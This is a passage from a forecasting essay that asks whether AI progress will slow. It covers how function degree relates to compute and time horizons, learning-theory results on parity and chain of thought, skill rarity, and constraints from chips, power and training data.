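Suppose instead that compute stops growing and researchers have the same amount every year. If they spend it all on one model that keeps learning, the total after t years is proportional to t. The degree then grows as the square root of t under the first cost and as the logarithm of t under the second. (If they train every new model from scratch on one year's compute, it doesn't grow at all.)

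All four cases in the next table start at degree 2. Each model uses the compute of its own year if compute is growing, while a single model accumulates compute over the years if it is constant.

| Year | Cost D², compute grows fivefold | Cost 100^D, compute grows fivefold | Cost D², constant compute | Cost 100^D, constant compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.35 | 2.8 | 2.15 |
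| 3 | 10 | 2.70 | 3.5 | 2.24 |
| 4 | 22 | 3.05 | 4.0 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 50 | 3.40 | 4.5 | 2.35 |
| Shape | exponential | linear | square root | logarithm |

A degree of 2.35 has no literal meaning, but one can picture a model that has learned the pairs and some of the triples.

If the cost of learning a function is a fixed power of its degree, the degree grows exponentially as long as compute does. With a cost of D^p and compute growing fivefold a year, the degree D grows by a factor of 5^(1/p) each year. Even at the 20th power, which Ord derived for the accuracy of text prediction, the degree would grow by 8% a year and double every eight and a half years. This growth is exponential, but few people would recognize it as such over five years.

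Linear growth requires each added degree to multiply the compute needed by the same factor. Available compute also grows by a fixed factor each year, so the degree rises by one at equal intervals. This is one way to get the logarithmic returns that Ord's Forethought essay describes. If learning a function of degree D takes compute proportional to 100^D, doubling the degree every year from 2 would require companies to increase compute 10,000-fold in the first year and 100 million-fold in the second.

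The number of inputs determines how long each one-degree increase takes. With 100,000 inputs (about the number of words in a novel) rather than 100, the degree would rise by only 0.14 a year, or one degree every seven years. The exact number of combinations of 100 medicines grows more slowly than 100^D. If the resources needed for learning grew in line with that number, going from single medicines to pairs would take 2.4 years and going from quadruples to quintuples 1.8 years, so the degree would rise slightly faster over time.

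None of these requirements would stop progress completely while compute keeps growing. That would happen only if functions of some degree could not be learned with any amount of compute, perhaps because data is missing. A hospital with 10,000 patients will probably never treat anyone who takes a given combination of five medicines, and no amount of computation on its records will reveal what the combination does. Beren says that a dataset must be large enough for rare features to appear repeatedly, and lists running out of new data among the reasons why a model stops learning.

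An older argument about self-improving AI shows how much depends on the assumption about resources. Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, supposes that the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows with its square. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. The next improvement would be 19%, and the series would end at an overall doubling. With the team's intelligence set at 1, these numbers follow from

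next = 2 × √current

which gives 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on, approaching 4.

Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, objects that Naam holds resources fixed, whereas a capable AI could obtain far more computers. The objection changes the result completely. If the compute available for research grew fivefold with every generation, the formula would become

next = 2 × √(current × compute)

and intelligence would settle into fivefold growth per generation, under the same square law that made it level off before.

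*Why AI may not foom* ("foom" is slang for runaway self-improvement) gives a more general condition for exponential growth in an AI that improves its own software. It sorts the possible improvements into tiers, each of which doubles the quality of the software. The doubling time stays constant if each tier is about twice as difficult as the last, because the AI doing the work is by then twice as good. Growth is slower than exponential if the difficulty more than doubles, as it does under Naam's square law, where each doubling is four times as difficult as the last.

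### From degree to time horizon

How long a task takes humans can depend on its degree in different ways, so a forecast of the degree alone does not determine a forecast of METR's time horizon.

One example is the function that tells whether a row of coins has an odd number of heads. Turning over any one coin changes the answer, so with 20 coins the function has degree 20. A person can count the heads at perhaps half a second per coin, which takes 10 seconds for 20 coins and 20 seconds for 40. The time a person needs is therefore proportional to the degree. If the degree of the functions models can learn grows linearly, so does the length of the longest row they can handle.

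Now consider a machine that breaks down only at one particular setting of several on/off switches. With 10 switches there are 1,024 settings, and with 11 there are 2,048. An engineer who has to test them all needs twice as long for every extra switch. For tasks like this one, a model that gains one degree doubles its time horizon:

h = H × 2^D

where H is a constant. If the degree grows by 0.35 a year, the horizon is H × 2^(0.35t), which is exponential growth with a doubling time of 2.9 years.

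| How the degree grows | Horizon if each degree adds an hour | Horizon if each degree doubles it |
|---|---|---|
| Exponentially (cost D², growing compute) | exponential | faster than exponential |
| Linearly (cost 100^D, growing compute) | linear, 21 minutes a year | exponential, doubling every 2.9 years |
| As the square root of time (cost D², constant compute) | square root of time | faster than any fixed power of time, slower than exponential |
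| As the logarithm of time (cost 100^D, constant compute) | logarithm of time | time to the power 0.15 |

An exponential horizon appears twice in this table, once where the degree grows exponentially and once where it grows linearly. METR's trend is therefore compatible with either, and we can't infer from the trend alone how hard it is to learn functions of a given degree.

If learning a function of degree D takes compute proportional to 100^D, and each added degree doubles the time horizon, then compute grows as the horizon to the power 6.6, since 2^6.6 is about 100. A compute requirement that is exponential in the degree is therefore only polynomial in the length of the horizon. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, raw compute grew even more slowly relative to METR's horizon, roughly as its square.

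The invented numbers do not match the actual pace. For the horizon to double every four months at 0.35 degrees a year, each added degree would have to bring 8.6 doublings, or a 380-fold increase. If each degree brings one doubling, keeping that pace means each added degree can multiply the compute needed by only 1.7, or by about 2.5 if better algorithms count as extra compute. So either an added degree makes models much more useful than in the switch example, or learning it takes far less compute than a blind search among 100 inputs. Degree may also have little to do with time horizons.

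Chain of thought makes the relation even harder to determine. A model that writes down "odd" or "even" after each coin combines only two things at a time, the previous result and the next coin. It no longer has to learn a function of degree 20, but it has to carry out 20 steps every time it does the task. *cs 2881r week 6 recursive self improvement*, a course post on LessWrong, accounts for such computation by defining ability as a time horizon at a fixed price and running time, for example $100 and an hour.

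Equal steps in ability can also differ greatly in value. Another LessWrong post, *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, guesses that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 50 IQ points, so going from 100 to 1,000 would take 18 such increases. Progress looks slow on that scale, but one commenter estimates that 30 points might raise the chance of solving a difficult problem from less than 5% to more than 50%. Gwern also questions whether solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards, since a small advantage on many tasks can compound.

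### What evidence each premise needs

To show that harder abilities have a higher degree, researchers would have to count how many facts a solver must combine in a range of real tasks, and find that models fail more often as the number rises, even among tasks that take people equally long. So far the support is informal. Beren's impression from training models is that they learn common, simple correlations first and later those that are rarer or have "more moving parts". But larger combinations also tend to be rarer, as with the medicines, so this doesn't separate the effect of degree from that of rarity.

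Text that people find difficult is not necessarily difficult for models. According to Beren, good models often predict difficult mathematics and code more accurately than random internet text. The steps of a proof follow logically from one another, which makes them easier to predict than a blogger's arbitrary changes of subject or odd choices of word.

The premise that functions of higher degree take disproportionately more compute to learn is easier to test, at least in the laboratory. One could train networks on functions of degree 4 and degree 8 and compare the compute needed to reach the same accuracy. The two estimates above imply that degree 8 would take either 4 times or 100 million times as much, so even a crude experiment could tell them apart. It would have to keep the type of training data the same, because better data can greatly reduce the compute needed to learn a skill. Beren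 thinks better data explains much of why some tiny models now outperform massive ones from a few years ago.

The result would be harder to apply to language models, because nobody knows the degree of most of what they learn from text. For human learners, *Learning is (Asymptotically) Computationally Inefficient, Choose Your Exponents Wisely* conjectures that the effort of studying a subject grows exponentially or faster, but the conjecture is based on personal observation.

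The measured difficulty might also apply only to perfect answers. Gwern's example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities and, in the worst case, takes an extreme amount of computation to solve exactly. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. Similarly, a pharmacist who knows every dangerous pair of medicines but no dangerous triple will still be right about most patients. This objection is strong for tasks where a nearly correct answer is nearly as good as a perfect one, but weaker for computer programs and proofs, where one missed interaction can ruin the whole result.

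The assumption about resources requires evidence about budgets, chips and algorithms. A steep compute requirement is not enough to predict a slowdown. Even if the compute needed to learn a function of degree D grows as 100^D, the degree rises by the same amount each year as long as available compute keeps growing fivefold a year. A forecaster who expects the yearly gains in degree to shrink has to show that growth in available compute will slow, or that the compute needed rises faster than exponentially with degree.

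To measure the link between degree and ability, researchers would need to know both the degree of each task and how long it takes a human. METR has human times for most of its tasks, but nobody seems to have published how many facts a solver has to combine in each one. With both numbers, researchers could plot the logarithm of the time against the degree. A straight line would mean that each added degree multiplies the time by a constant factor, as with the switches. If plotting the time itself gave a straight line, each added degree would add a constant amount of time, as with the coins.

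## What learning theory shows about degree and cost

Theorists have tested whether the resources needed to learn a function grow exponentially with its degree, using small artificial problems where they know the exact degree. The resources do grow exponentially for some learning algorithms, and for neural networks that have to find a large combination of inputs all at once. Neural networks need far fewer resources when they can build up the combination a few inputs at a time.

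### Kernel methods

Kernel methods provide the clearest support for the premise. For the pharmacist's problem, a kernel method would compare patients' lists of medicines and give the most similar patients the most weight. Because its measure of similarity is fixed, it never learns that only a few medicines matter.

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) proved in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* that a kernel method needs more than about d^k examples to fit a function of degree k, where d is the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, this gives the following limits.

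| Number of examples | Highest degree a kernel method can fit |
|---|---|
| 100 to 10,000 | 1 |
| 10,000 to 1 million | 2 |
| 1 million to 100 million | 3 |
| 100 million to 10 billion | 4 |

Each added degree multiplies the number of examples by 100, the same steep rise as in the 100^D example.

The proof assumes that inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions and that the similarity measure treats all directions alike. Real data are much less even, so a kernel method that suits the data may need fewer examples.

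The result matters for neural networks because very wide ones can behave like kernel methods. If training barely moves the weights from their random starting values, the network's inner features stay as they were, and it learns only how to combine them. Ghorbani and colleagues simulated two simplified networks of this kind. One did no better than a constant guess on a simple quadratic function, and the other did no better on a cubic one with 30 or 50 inputs. A full network with about d neurons can represent both functions, but the researchers showed this for the cubic by picking some of the weights to suit it, so we don't know from this whether training would find such weights.

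### Parity and the missing signal

Parity is the standard example of a function that ordinary neural-network training fails to learn. If the inputs are d random bits, written as +1 and −1, the parity of k hidden bits is their product, a single term of degree k. Someone who knows all but one of the hidden bits can predict the parity no better than chance.

The difficulty does not come from a lack of data, since 22 yes-or-no answers can in principle identify 4 hidden positions among 100, just as with the medicines. There is even a fast way to do it, as Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, point out. Each example gives an equation saying that the bits in the hidden positions add up to an odd or an even number. Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, then finds the positions with about d examples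 and d³ steps. For 100 bits, that is about 100 examples and a million steps, whether the number of hidden bits is 4 or 50. A high degree therefore doesn't make a function expensive for every algorithm. (This one needs correct answers, since a few wrong ones make the equations contradict each other.)

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. A computer works out how a small change in each weight would affect the average error, and then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. For parity, this average says almost nothing about where the hidden bits are. According to a result that Kim and Suzuki use, the variance of the gradient from one possible hidden set to another is at most

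F² / M

where F is a bound on the size of the gradient and M is the number of possible sets. The typical variation is the square root of this, F/√M.

| Hidden bits | Possible sets | Typical variation in the gradient, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 100 | 3.9 million | 1 part in 2,000 |
| 32 of 64 | 1.8 × 10^18 | 1 part in 1.4 billion |

Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so a learner needs very roughly as many examples as there are possible sets to distinguish the variation from random error. Four million examples is a small dataset, but 1.8 × 10^18 is more than anyone has.

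Kim and Suzuki's hardness theorem covers only cases like the second row, where the number of hidden bits grows in proportion to the total number of bits, d. It is also weaker than the usual summary, that gradient descent cannot learn parity in polynomial time. The exponential barrier appears only if the number of examples is also exponential in d. With d^15 examples, the theorem rules out success only in fewer than about d steps. For 64 bits, this means 10^27 examples and 64 steps, and real training runs take far more steps. The proof also assumes that an adversary chooses the small errors in the gradient, and it doesn't rule out networks specially built to imitate Gaussian elimination.

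The experiment in the same paper is more persuasive. Kim and Suzuki gave a small transformer 100,000 examples of 64 bits, where the answer depended on a hidden set of 32, and trained it on the final answers. It never did better than guessing, and adding layers didn't help. Gaussian elimination needs only about 64 examples to solve this problem, so a lack of data doesn't explain the failure.

### The size of the leap

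A lone product is an extreme case, because no part of it is of any use without the rest. Abbe and colleagues compare it with a function that also contains the smaller terms:

staircase: z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

lone product: z₁z₂z₃z₄

Each z is +1 or −1, and the four relevant inputs are hidden among d inputs in total. Both functions have degree 4, and a kernel method needs on the order of d⁴ examples to learn either one.

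A neural network learns the staircase much faster than the lone product. The staircase's first term makes z₁ correlate with the output on its own, so the gradient points clearly towards it. Once the network responds to z₁, the term z₁z₂ makes z₂ easy to find, and so on for the later terms. The lone product has no simpler term to learn first. For a product of k inputs out of d, the gradient towards the right ones initially has a strength of only about d^(−(k−1)/2). With d = 1,000 and k = 4, that is 1 part in 31,600. The number of examples needed grows as the inverse square of this strength, so the network needs about a billion.

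The leap of a function measures this difference. To find it, put the terms in the order that keeps the jumps as small as possible, and count how many new inputs each term adds to those already seen. The largest count is the leap. The staircase has a leap of 1 and the lone product a leap of 4. The function

z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇

has a degree of 6 but a leap of 4, because its terms add one, two and four new inputs. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that the number of training steps, with one new example per step, is about

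d^max(leap − 1, 1)

The table applies this to 1,000 inputs and leaves out constants, logarithms and the accuracy required.

| Function | Degree | Leap | Examples for a kernel method | Steps for a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase up to z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 | 1 | 10^12 | 1,000 |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄ alone | 4 | 4 | 10^12 | 1 billion |
| Staircase up to z₁z₂…z₈ | 8 | 1 | 10^24 | 1,000 |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄ + z₁z₂…z₈ | 8 | 4 | 10^24 | 1 billion |
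| z₁z₂…z₈ alone | 8 | 8 | 10^24 | 10^21 |

At a thousand steps a second, the three different values in the last column correspond to one second, 12 days and about 30 billion years. The three functions of degree 8 range from the shortest of these times to the longest. Doubling the degree from 4 to 8 adds almost no time if the leap stays the same, although the constants that the table omits do depend on the degree.

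In one experiment, Abbe and colleagues trained a network of 300 neurons on d = 100 inputs. The target was a sum of four products, of 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs, each including all the inputs of the previous one. The error stayed level for long periods and dropped suddenly each time the network found the next group of inputs. The drops came after roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps, matching the prediction for leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5 new inputs. A kernel method would need on the order of 100^14 examples to learn the same function.

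The general rule remains a conjecture. It requires the number of relevant inputs to stay small and fixed while the total number grows, and it allows for rare exceptions at special values of the coefficients. The main proof covers networks with two layers, inputs that follow a bell curve, and sums of products in which each product contains the previous one and adds at least two new factors. The proof also uses a modified training procedure that trains the first layer before the second and caps the weights. Earlier work cited by Abbe and colleagues dealt with leaps of 1.

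Learning could take fewer examples than the rule implies. The analysis uses each example only once, but Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a learner that reuses examples needs only about d^max(leap/2, 1) of them. For a leap of 4 and 1,000 inputs, that would reduce the number of examples from a billion to a million, though it would not necessarily reduce computation. Larger models can also often learn parities from fewer examples, according to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025).

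It could also be higher, because the network has to fit the function as well as find the relevant inputs. Suppose a function has one simple term for each relevant input, plus the parity of many of those inputs. The simple terms reveal which inputs matter, so the leap is 1, but the network still has to fit a product of many inputs. Abbe and colleagues warn that this may be hard. Even with three relevant inputs, their two-layer network found the right ones quickly but then struggled to fit the function. A five-layer network did better.

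Depth also helps. If each layer of a network multiplies pairs of features from the layer below, the degree doubles with every layer, from 1 to 2, 4 and 8. *Backward Feature Correction* (2020) proves that deep networks can learn certain functions of this kind with a polynomial number of examples and steps, if the layers of the target function differ enough in strength. By the paper's lower bound, kernel methods need at least a thousandth as many examples as there are possible combinations of inputs, or about 2 × 10^16 examples for degree 8 and 1,000 inputs.

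The theory therefore supports a narrower premise than the one about degree, namely that the amount of training needed rises exponentially with the number of inputs a network has to combine at once. Predicting a slowdown from this would require showing that harder tasks make networks combine more inputs at once, since a higher degree alone may require little extra training.

### How intermediate steps shrink the leap

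A chain of thought can turn one large product into a staircase of small ones. To find the parity of 32 hidden bits, a model can multiply them in pairs to get 16 results, then multiply those in pairs, and so on until one number is left. This takes 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 31 small multiplications. If the training examples include all the intermediate results, the model only has to learn which two earlier values to multiply for each one. Among 64 bits there are 2,016 possible pairs, compared with 1.8 × 10^18 possible sets of 32.

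Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved that with the intermediate results, a simple recurrent network (one that reads its input piece by piece) learns the parity of half the bits in a polynomial number of updates. Without them, gradient-based training needs exponentially many. In their analysis, the training required grows polynomially with the number of steps but exponentially with the number of earlier results that a single step combines.

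Wies and colleagues show that the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the steps in the chain, so with 31 steps and an error rate of 0.1% each, it is at most 3.1%. They also extend the proof from parity to every function a computer can calculate in polynomial time, provided the training data contain enough intermediate results. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn some of these functions from final answers alone.

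Kim and Suzuki obtained a stronger result for a one-layer transformer, which learns parity in a single update of its weights. It learns this fast largely because they built the rule for multiplying two bits into the network in advance, so training only had to find which bits to multiply. In their experiment with 32 hidden bits, the transformer solved the task when it received the correct earlier results during training. When it had to rely on its own earlier results, errors accumulated and it failed. Once they added a filter that blocked uninformative intermediate results, it succeeded again, learning the levels of pairing one after another.

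Intermediate steps also reduce the amount of data needed. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) shows that a learner that sees worked solutions from a single source can identify all the hidden bits from a number of examples proportional to log(d/δ), where d is the total number of bits and δ is the accepted chance of failure. For 100 bits and a 1% chance of failure, that logarithm is about 9. Identifying 50 hidden positions among 100 takes about 96 bits of information, and a final answer alone supplies at most one bit, so a learner that sees only final answers needs at least about 96 examples.

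All these proofs assume that someone supplies correct intermediate steps for at least some examples. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) studies parity with a more realistic mixture, in which most examples give only the answer and a few also show the steps. A transformer first learns to imitate the mixture and then gets rewards for correct answers. Answering directly is right about half the time, but writing out the steps can be right every time, so the rewards should favor writing them out. A small share of worked examples can therefore be enough for the model to learn parity.

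Rewards alone may not be enough if the model has never seen the steps. If a solution has 20 steps and the model has a 50% chance of getting each one right, it produces a completely correct solution only about once in a million attempts, so it hardly ever receives a reward. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* describes a remedy that requires a complete solution to start from. Training begins by revealing most of that solution and letting the model complete the rest, then reveals less and less. In the ideal case, the model needs about two attempts for each of the 20 steps, or 40 in all. On the paper's test problem, where every bit of the solution is the parity of three others, revealing part of the solution also reduces the degree of what remains from 3 to 2.

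A model trained on written steps may later be able to do without them. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) first train a transformer on full chains of thought, then remove the steps one at a time until it gives the answer directly. They prove that this works for parity in a simplified one-layer transformer. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) has a similar proof for a transformer with one layer per level of pairing, or five layers for 32 hidden bits. The finished network computes the full product in one pass, although it could not have learned to do so from the answers alone. The function's degree alone therefore can't determine how hard it is to learn, because that also depends on how the network is trained.

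Tsilivis and colleagues also tested how reliable the result is. Their transformers had to keep a running total over 15 to 25 steps, starting again from zero at a fixed number, like the hours on a clock. The task appeared hardest to internalise when that number was prime, and wide networks did better than deep ones with the same number of parameters. As the researchers removed steps, accuracy fell on inputs unlike those in training, such as those with larger numbers on average, apparently because the networks had found shortcuts that work only for typical inputs.

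Internalisation could in principle let the staircase continue. Once a skill that took 20 written steps becomes a single step, the model could combine it with other such skills in a longer chain without a large leap. This is speculation, because the proofs cover only one function at a time. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) notes that even the general claim that functions with many interacting inputs need a chain of thought to be learnable is still unproven.

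### Rarity as a rival explanation

Cost can also rise faster than ability when all tasks are equally complicated. In the quanta model of Michaud and colleagues, a network's ability consists of many separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks. Some skills come up constantly in the training data and others almost never. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) works out a version of this idea in full detail.

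They rank the skills from the most to the least common and assume that skill i makes up a share of the data proportional to

i^(−(α+1))

where α is a positive constant. If a network has to see a skill a certain number of times to learn it, the amount of data it needs before it learns skill n is proportional to

n^(α+1)

By then it has usually learned the more common skills. The table shows the result for α = 0.6, the value used in their experiments.

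| Skills learned | Data needed, relative to the first skill | Data per skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 40 | 4 |
| 100 | 1,600 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 63,000 | 63 |

The cost is superlinear but still polynomial. Doubling the number of skills takes about three times the data at every point in the table.

Nam and colleagues trained a two-layer network on five parity tasks, each with 3 hidden bits among 32. The network learned the tasks from most to least frequent, each along its own S-shaped curve. Once a single number had been fitted to the first task, the theory predicted when the network would learn the other four, whether the researchers increased the training time, the data or the size of the network. All five tasks have degree 3 and a leap of 3, so differences in difficulty cannot explain why some took longer.

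The same model produces scaling laws. If the network has learned n skills, the error that remains comes from all the rarer ones and is proportional to n^(−α). Learning n skills takes a number of parameters proportional to n and a number of training steps proportional to n^(α+1). Compute is the product of the two, so

compute ∝ n^(α+2)

error ∝ compute^(−α/(α+2))

To match the exponent of 0.05 in OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, α has to be about 0.105. A million times the compute would then halve the error, as in Ord's calculation, but multiply the number of skills by about 720. Doubling the number of skills would take 4.3 times the compute, so if compute grew fivefold a year, the number would slightly more than double each year. On this account, prediction error can fall slowly while what a model can do grows exponentially.

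That conclusion relies on a strong simplification, because real abilities build on one another and are not equally useful. It still shows that a steep scaling law can arise without any increase in degree.

Degree and rarity usually go together, but laboratory results can separate their effects. All of Kim and Suzuki's 100,000 examples concerned the same parity, so rarity could not have caused the failure. Nam and colleagues found that the training needed rose even when degree stayed constant. The two causes also have different remedies. Selecting data helps with rarity: if a skill appears in one document in a billion on the web but one in a thousand in a selected collection, the collection provides as many examples with a millionth of the data. When the difficulty is high degree, as with a lone product of 32 bits, more examples help very little, but a few worked solutions may be enough.

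### From artificial problems to language models

A model can keep improving as it grows only if its training data contain a nearly continuous range of features, each slightly harder or rarer than the last. If the data are too simple, the model soon has nothing left to learn. If the gap to the next feature is too wide, or only noise remains, more compute brings no improvement. Large collections of natural text seem to meet this condition, since prediction error has fallen smoothly over many tenfold increases in compute.

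Text would then resemble what Abbe and colleagues call a staircase more than a single product. This is plausible because people learn subjects gradually and write textbooks and worked examples for others learning the same way. Developers also wouldn't have to sort the material from easy to hard, because the network learns the staircase function's terms from smallest to largest even though every example contains all of them.

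But the smooth fall in error is only weak evidence for small leaps. In the model that Nam and colleagues solved, the total error also falls smoothly, although the network learns each skill quite suddenly. With thousands of skills, a long wait for one of them would hardly show in the average, and a feature so large that no model has found it yet would not show at all.

The proofs also concern independent bits or numbers, whereas the words in a sentence depend heavily on their neighbours. This probably makes language easier to learn, because understanding half of a sentence helps in guessing the next word, while knowing half of the bits in a parity doesn't help in guessing the parity. Lone products do exist outside mathematics (a four-digit PIN works only if all four digits are right), but they are probably uncommon in ordinary text.

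Experiments on language tasks agree with the theory about intermediate steps. Wies and colleagues cite a study in which a model added eight-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy after training on the intermediate calculations, but only about 35% without them. Tsilivis and colleagues report that others taught models to multiply, which had seemed impossible to learn directly, by gradually removing the intermediate steps. Results on more sophisticated reasoning were mixed, and one study found that the internalised skill could be tied to specific patterns. Current models still depend on written steps. Even GPT-6 Astra has a much shorter estimated time horizon without a chain of thought than older models have with one, though the estimates are based on different tasks.

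None of these experiments measures the leap of a realistic task, and nobody seems to know how to measure it for text, so we can't use the formulas to make a numerical forecast. If d were the 100,000 words of a novel, a leap of 4 would take 10^15 steps, but a trained model works with features it has already learned, and nobody knows how many of those it has to search through.

The theory is more useful for telling which tasks are likely to need a lot of training. Where people have written out their reasoning, or can be paid to, a model can learn even long and complicated tasks in small steps, and the main difficulty is likely to be that examples are rare. Large leaps are more likely to be needed in original research, where no worked solution exists and a partly correct idea may look no better than a wrong one. A model would then have to find the whole combination by trial and error, and the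 training needed could rise as steeply as it does for parity. But many research problems do have signs of partial progress, such as a simpler case that works or a measurement that improves slightly, and each of these makes the next leap smaller.

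## Whether compute, money, power and data can keep growing

People on all three sides accept that the present pace of progress depends on companies multiplying their compute every year. Current building plans allow fast growth until about 2028. For growth to stay fast after that, AI companies' revenue would have to keep multiplying at a size where other companies' growth has slowed.

### Training compute and the supply of chips

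Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. The largest training run of known size is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. OpenAI and Anthropic no longer publish such figures, so there is little data after early 2025.

Some models don't fit the trend. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, suspects in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026) that OpenAI built GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5.1 on the same underlying model. If so, a year and a half of progress came from what OpenAI did after the first stage of training rather than from a larger first stage.

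Part of the growth in training compute comes from longer training runs, whose length has increased by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI expects them to reach nine months around 2027. Making runs longer than that has little benefit, because a competitor who starts later can use better chips and methods. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth in compute would fall to about 3.6-fold, unless companies added chips faster to compensate.

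The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the size of training runs. The computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI found that they were not statistically significant and might reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

The leading companies have outpaced the supply by taking a larger share of it. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest ran things like recommendation systems and smaller models. In Epoch AI's example, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's total triples. After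 t years their share is

20% × (4/3)^t

which passes 40% after about two and a half years and 80% within five. If four or five companies grow this fast, the room runs out sooner. From then on, fourfold growth would require the world's investment in AI hardware to more than double every year, even after allowing for better chips.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the shortage in 2025 was in high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging (the step that joins processors to memory), not in processors. Memory now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024. Processors may become scarce later. One reader of Nesov's estimated in 2025 that AI used only 5% to 10% of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, so it could still take over a lot of capacity from phones and computers. Another reader expected chip factories to become a limit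 around 2028.

Customers already face a shortage of compute. By May 2026, renting a chip for an hour cost about 30% more than at the start of the year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens the world can generate grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold.

### Power and building time

Companies can afford the electricity. A one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and only $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. But companies find it hard to get that much power to one place quickly.

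OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The company expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold in 2024 and 2025. Its computing power will grow faster than its capacity, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

The largest single sites may fall behind their trend sooner. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis now holds the record, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s (an Nvidia chip used as the common unit). At that pace, the record would reach 6 million by January 2028. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that Meta's Hyperion will have 3.7 million by then. If that were the record, the doubling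 time would be about 11 months. Another company could still build a larger site, and developers can spread one training run over several sites.

Gigawatt sites take about two years to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that such delays are enough to slow growth. When a project costs hundreds of billions of dollars and the returns are uncertain, investors prefer to build one stage and see what it earns before deciding on the next. Larger projects take longer, so investors make these decisions less often. This seems right about cautious investors, but companies that fear losing a race may order the next stage before the last one has earned anything, as most of them have so far.

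### Human text and its substitutes

Human text is the input closest to running out. The amount a model needs grows more slowly than compute, because developers divide additional compute between a bigger network and more text. Training compute C is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters that process each token and D is the number of tokens. If r is the best ratio of D to N,

D = √(r × C / 6)

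so a hundredfold increase in compute calls for only ten times as much text.

The best ratio has risen from about 20 tokens per parameter for DeepMind's Chinchilla to 40 for Meta's Llama 3. Many newer models are sparse, meaning that each token passes through only a small part of the network. This saves compute but requires more text per active parameter. Nesov estimates in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) that the best ratio is 240 for a network that uses one part in 32 at a time. The formula then gives these amounts.

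| Training compute | Text needed | If repeated 5 times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^27 operations | 400 trillion tokens | 80 trillion |
| 5 × 10^28 operations | 1,400 trillion tokens | 280 trillion |

The largest datasets developers had disclosed by then held 36 to 40 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, held about 240 trillion before 2023, most of it unfiltered. Nesov cites experiments in which text repeated up to five times was almost as useful as new text, and text repeated 15 times was still somewhat useful. By his newer estimates, the largest model of 2028 will have less than a quarter of the text it could use, and the largest model of 2031 will have about a fifteenth.

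A data shortage like this makes compute less productive but not useless. The estimates also depend on what data developers have collected privately, which one of Nesov's readers points out could include a lot of video and code from customers.

Developers can also produce training data. A model writes many solutions to a problem, a program discards the wrong ones, and the rest become new training text. Neither this method nor practice in training environments needs new human text, but both need compute and a reliable way to check results. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned superhuman chess by playing itself, so training on checkable results can produce abilities not found in human data.

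Nesov doubted in 2025 that reinforcement learning was doing this for language models. He cites a study that gave models up to several hundred attempts at each problem. With few attempts, models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than the original models did. The original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the benchmark. The training had apparently made the models more likely to find solutions they already found occasionally, and less likely to find others. But the training runs were short, at most 450 steps in the comparison Nesov describes, and companies have since trained for much longer. The steady rise of the ECI does not suggest that they soon reached such a limit.

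### Better algorithms

Estimates of how much algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given result range from about threefold to about 60-fold a year, largely because they measure different things.

The lowest estimates are based on how much compute it takes to reach a fixed prediction error on text. They leave out most of what developers do after the first stage of training, such as teaching a model to reason. The highest estimates are based on how much compute it takes to reach a fixed benchmark score. They include the gains from later training and better data, but also from any training aimed at that test. They also count small models that imitate large ones, but leave out the compute used to train the large ones. The estimates also depend on the size of the training run, since some improvements save a larger share of the compute in big runs than in small ones.

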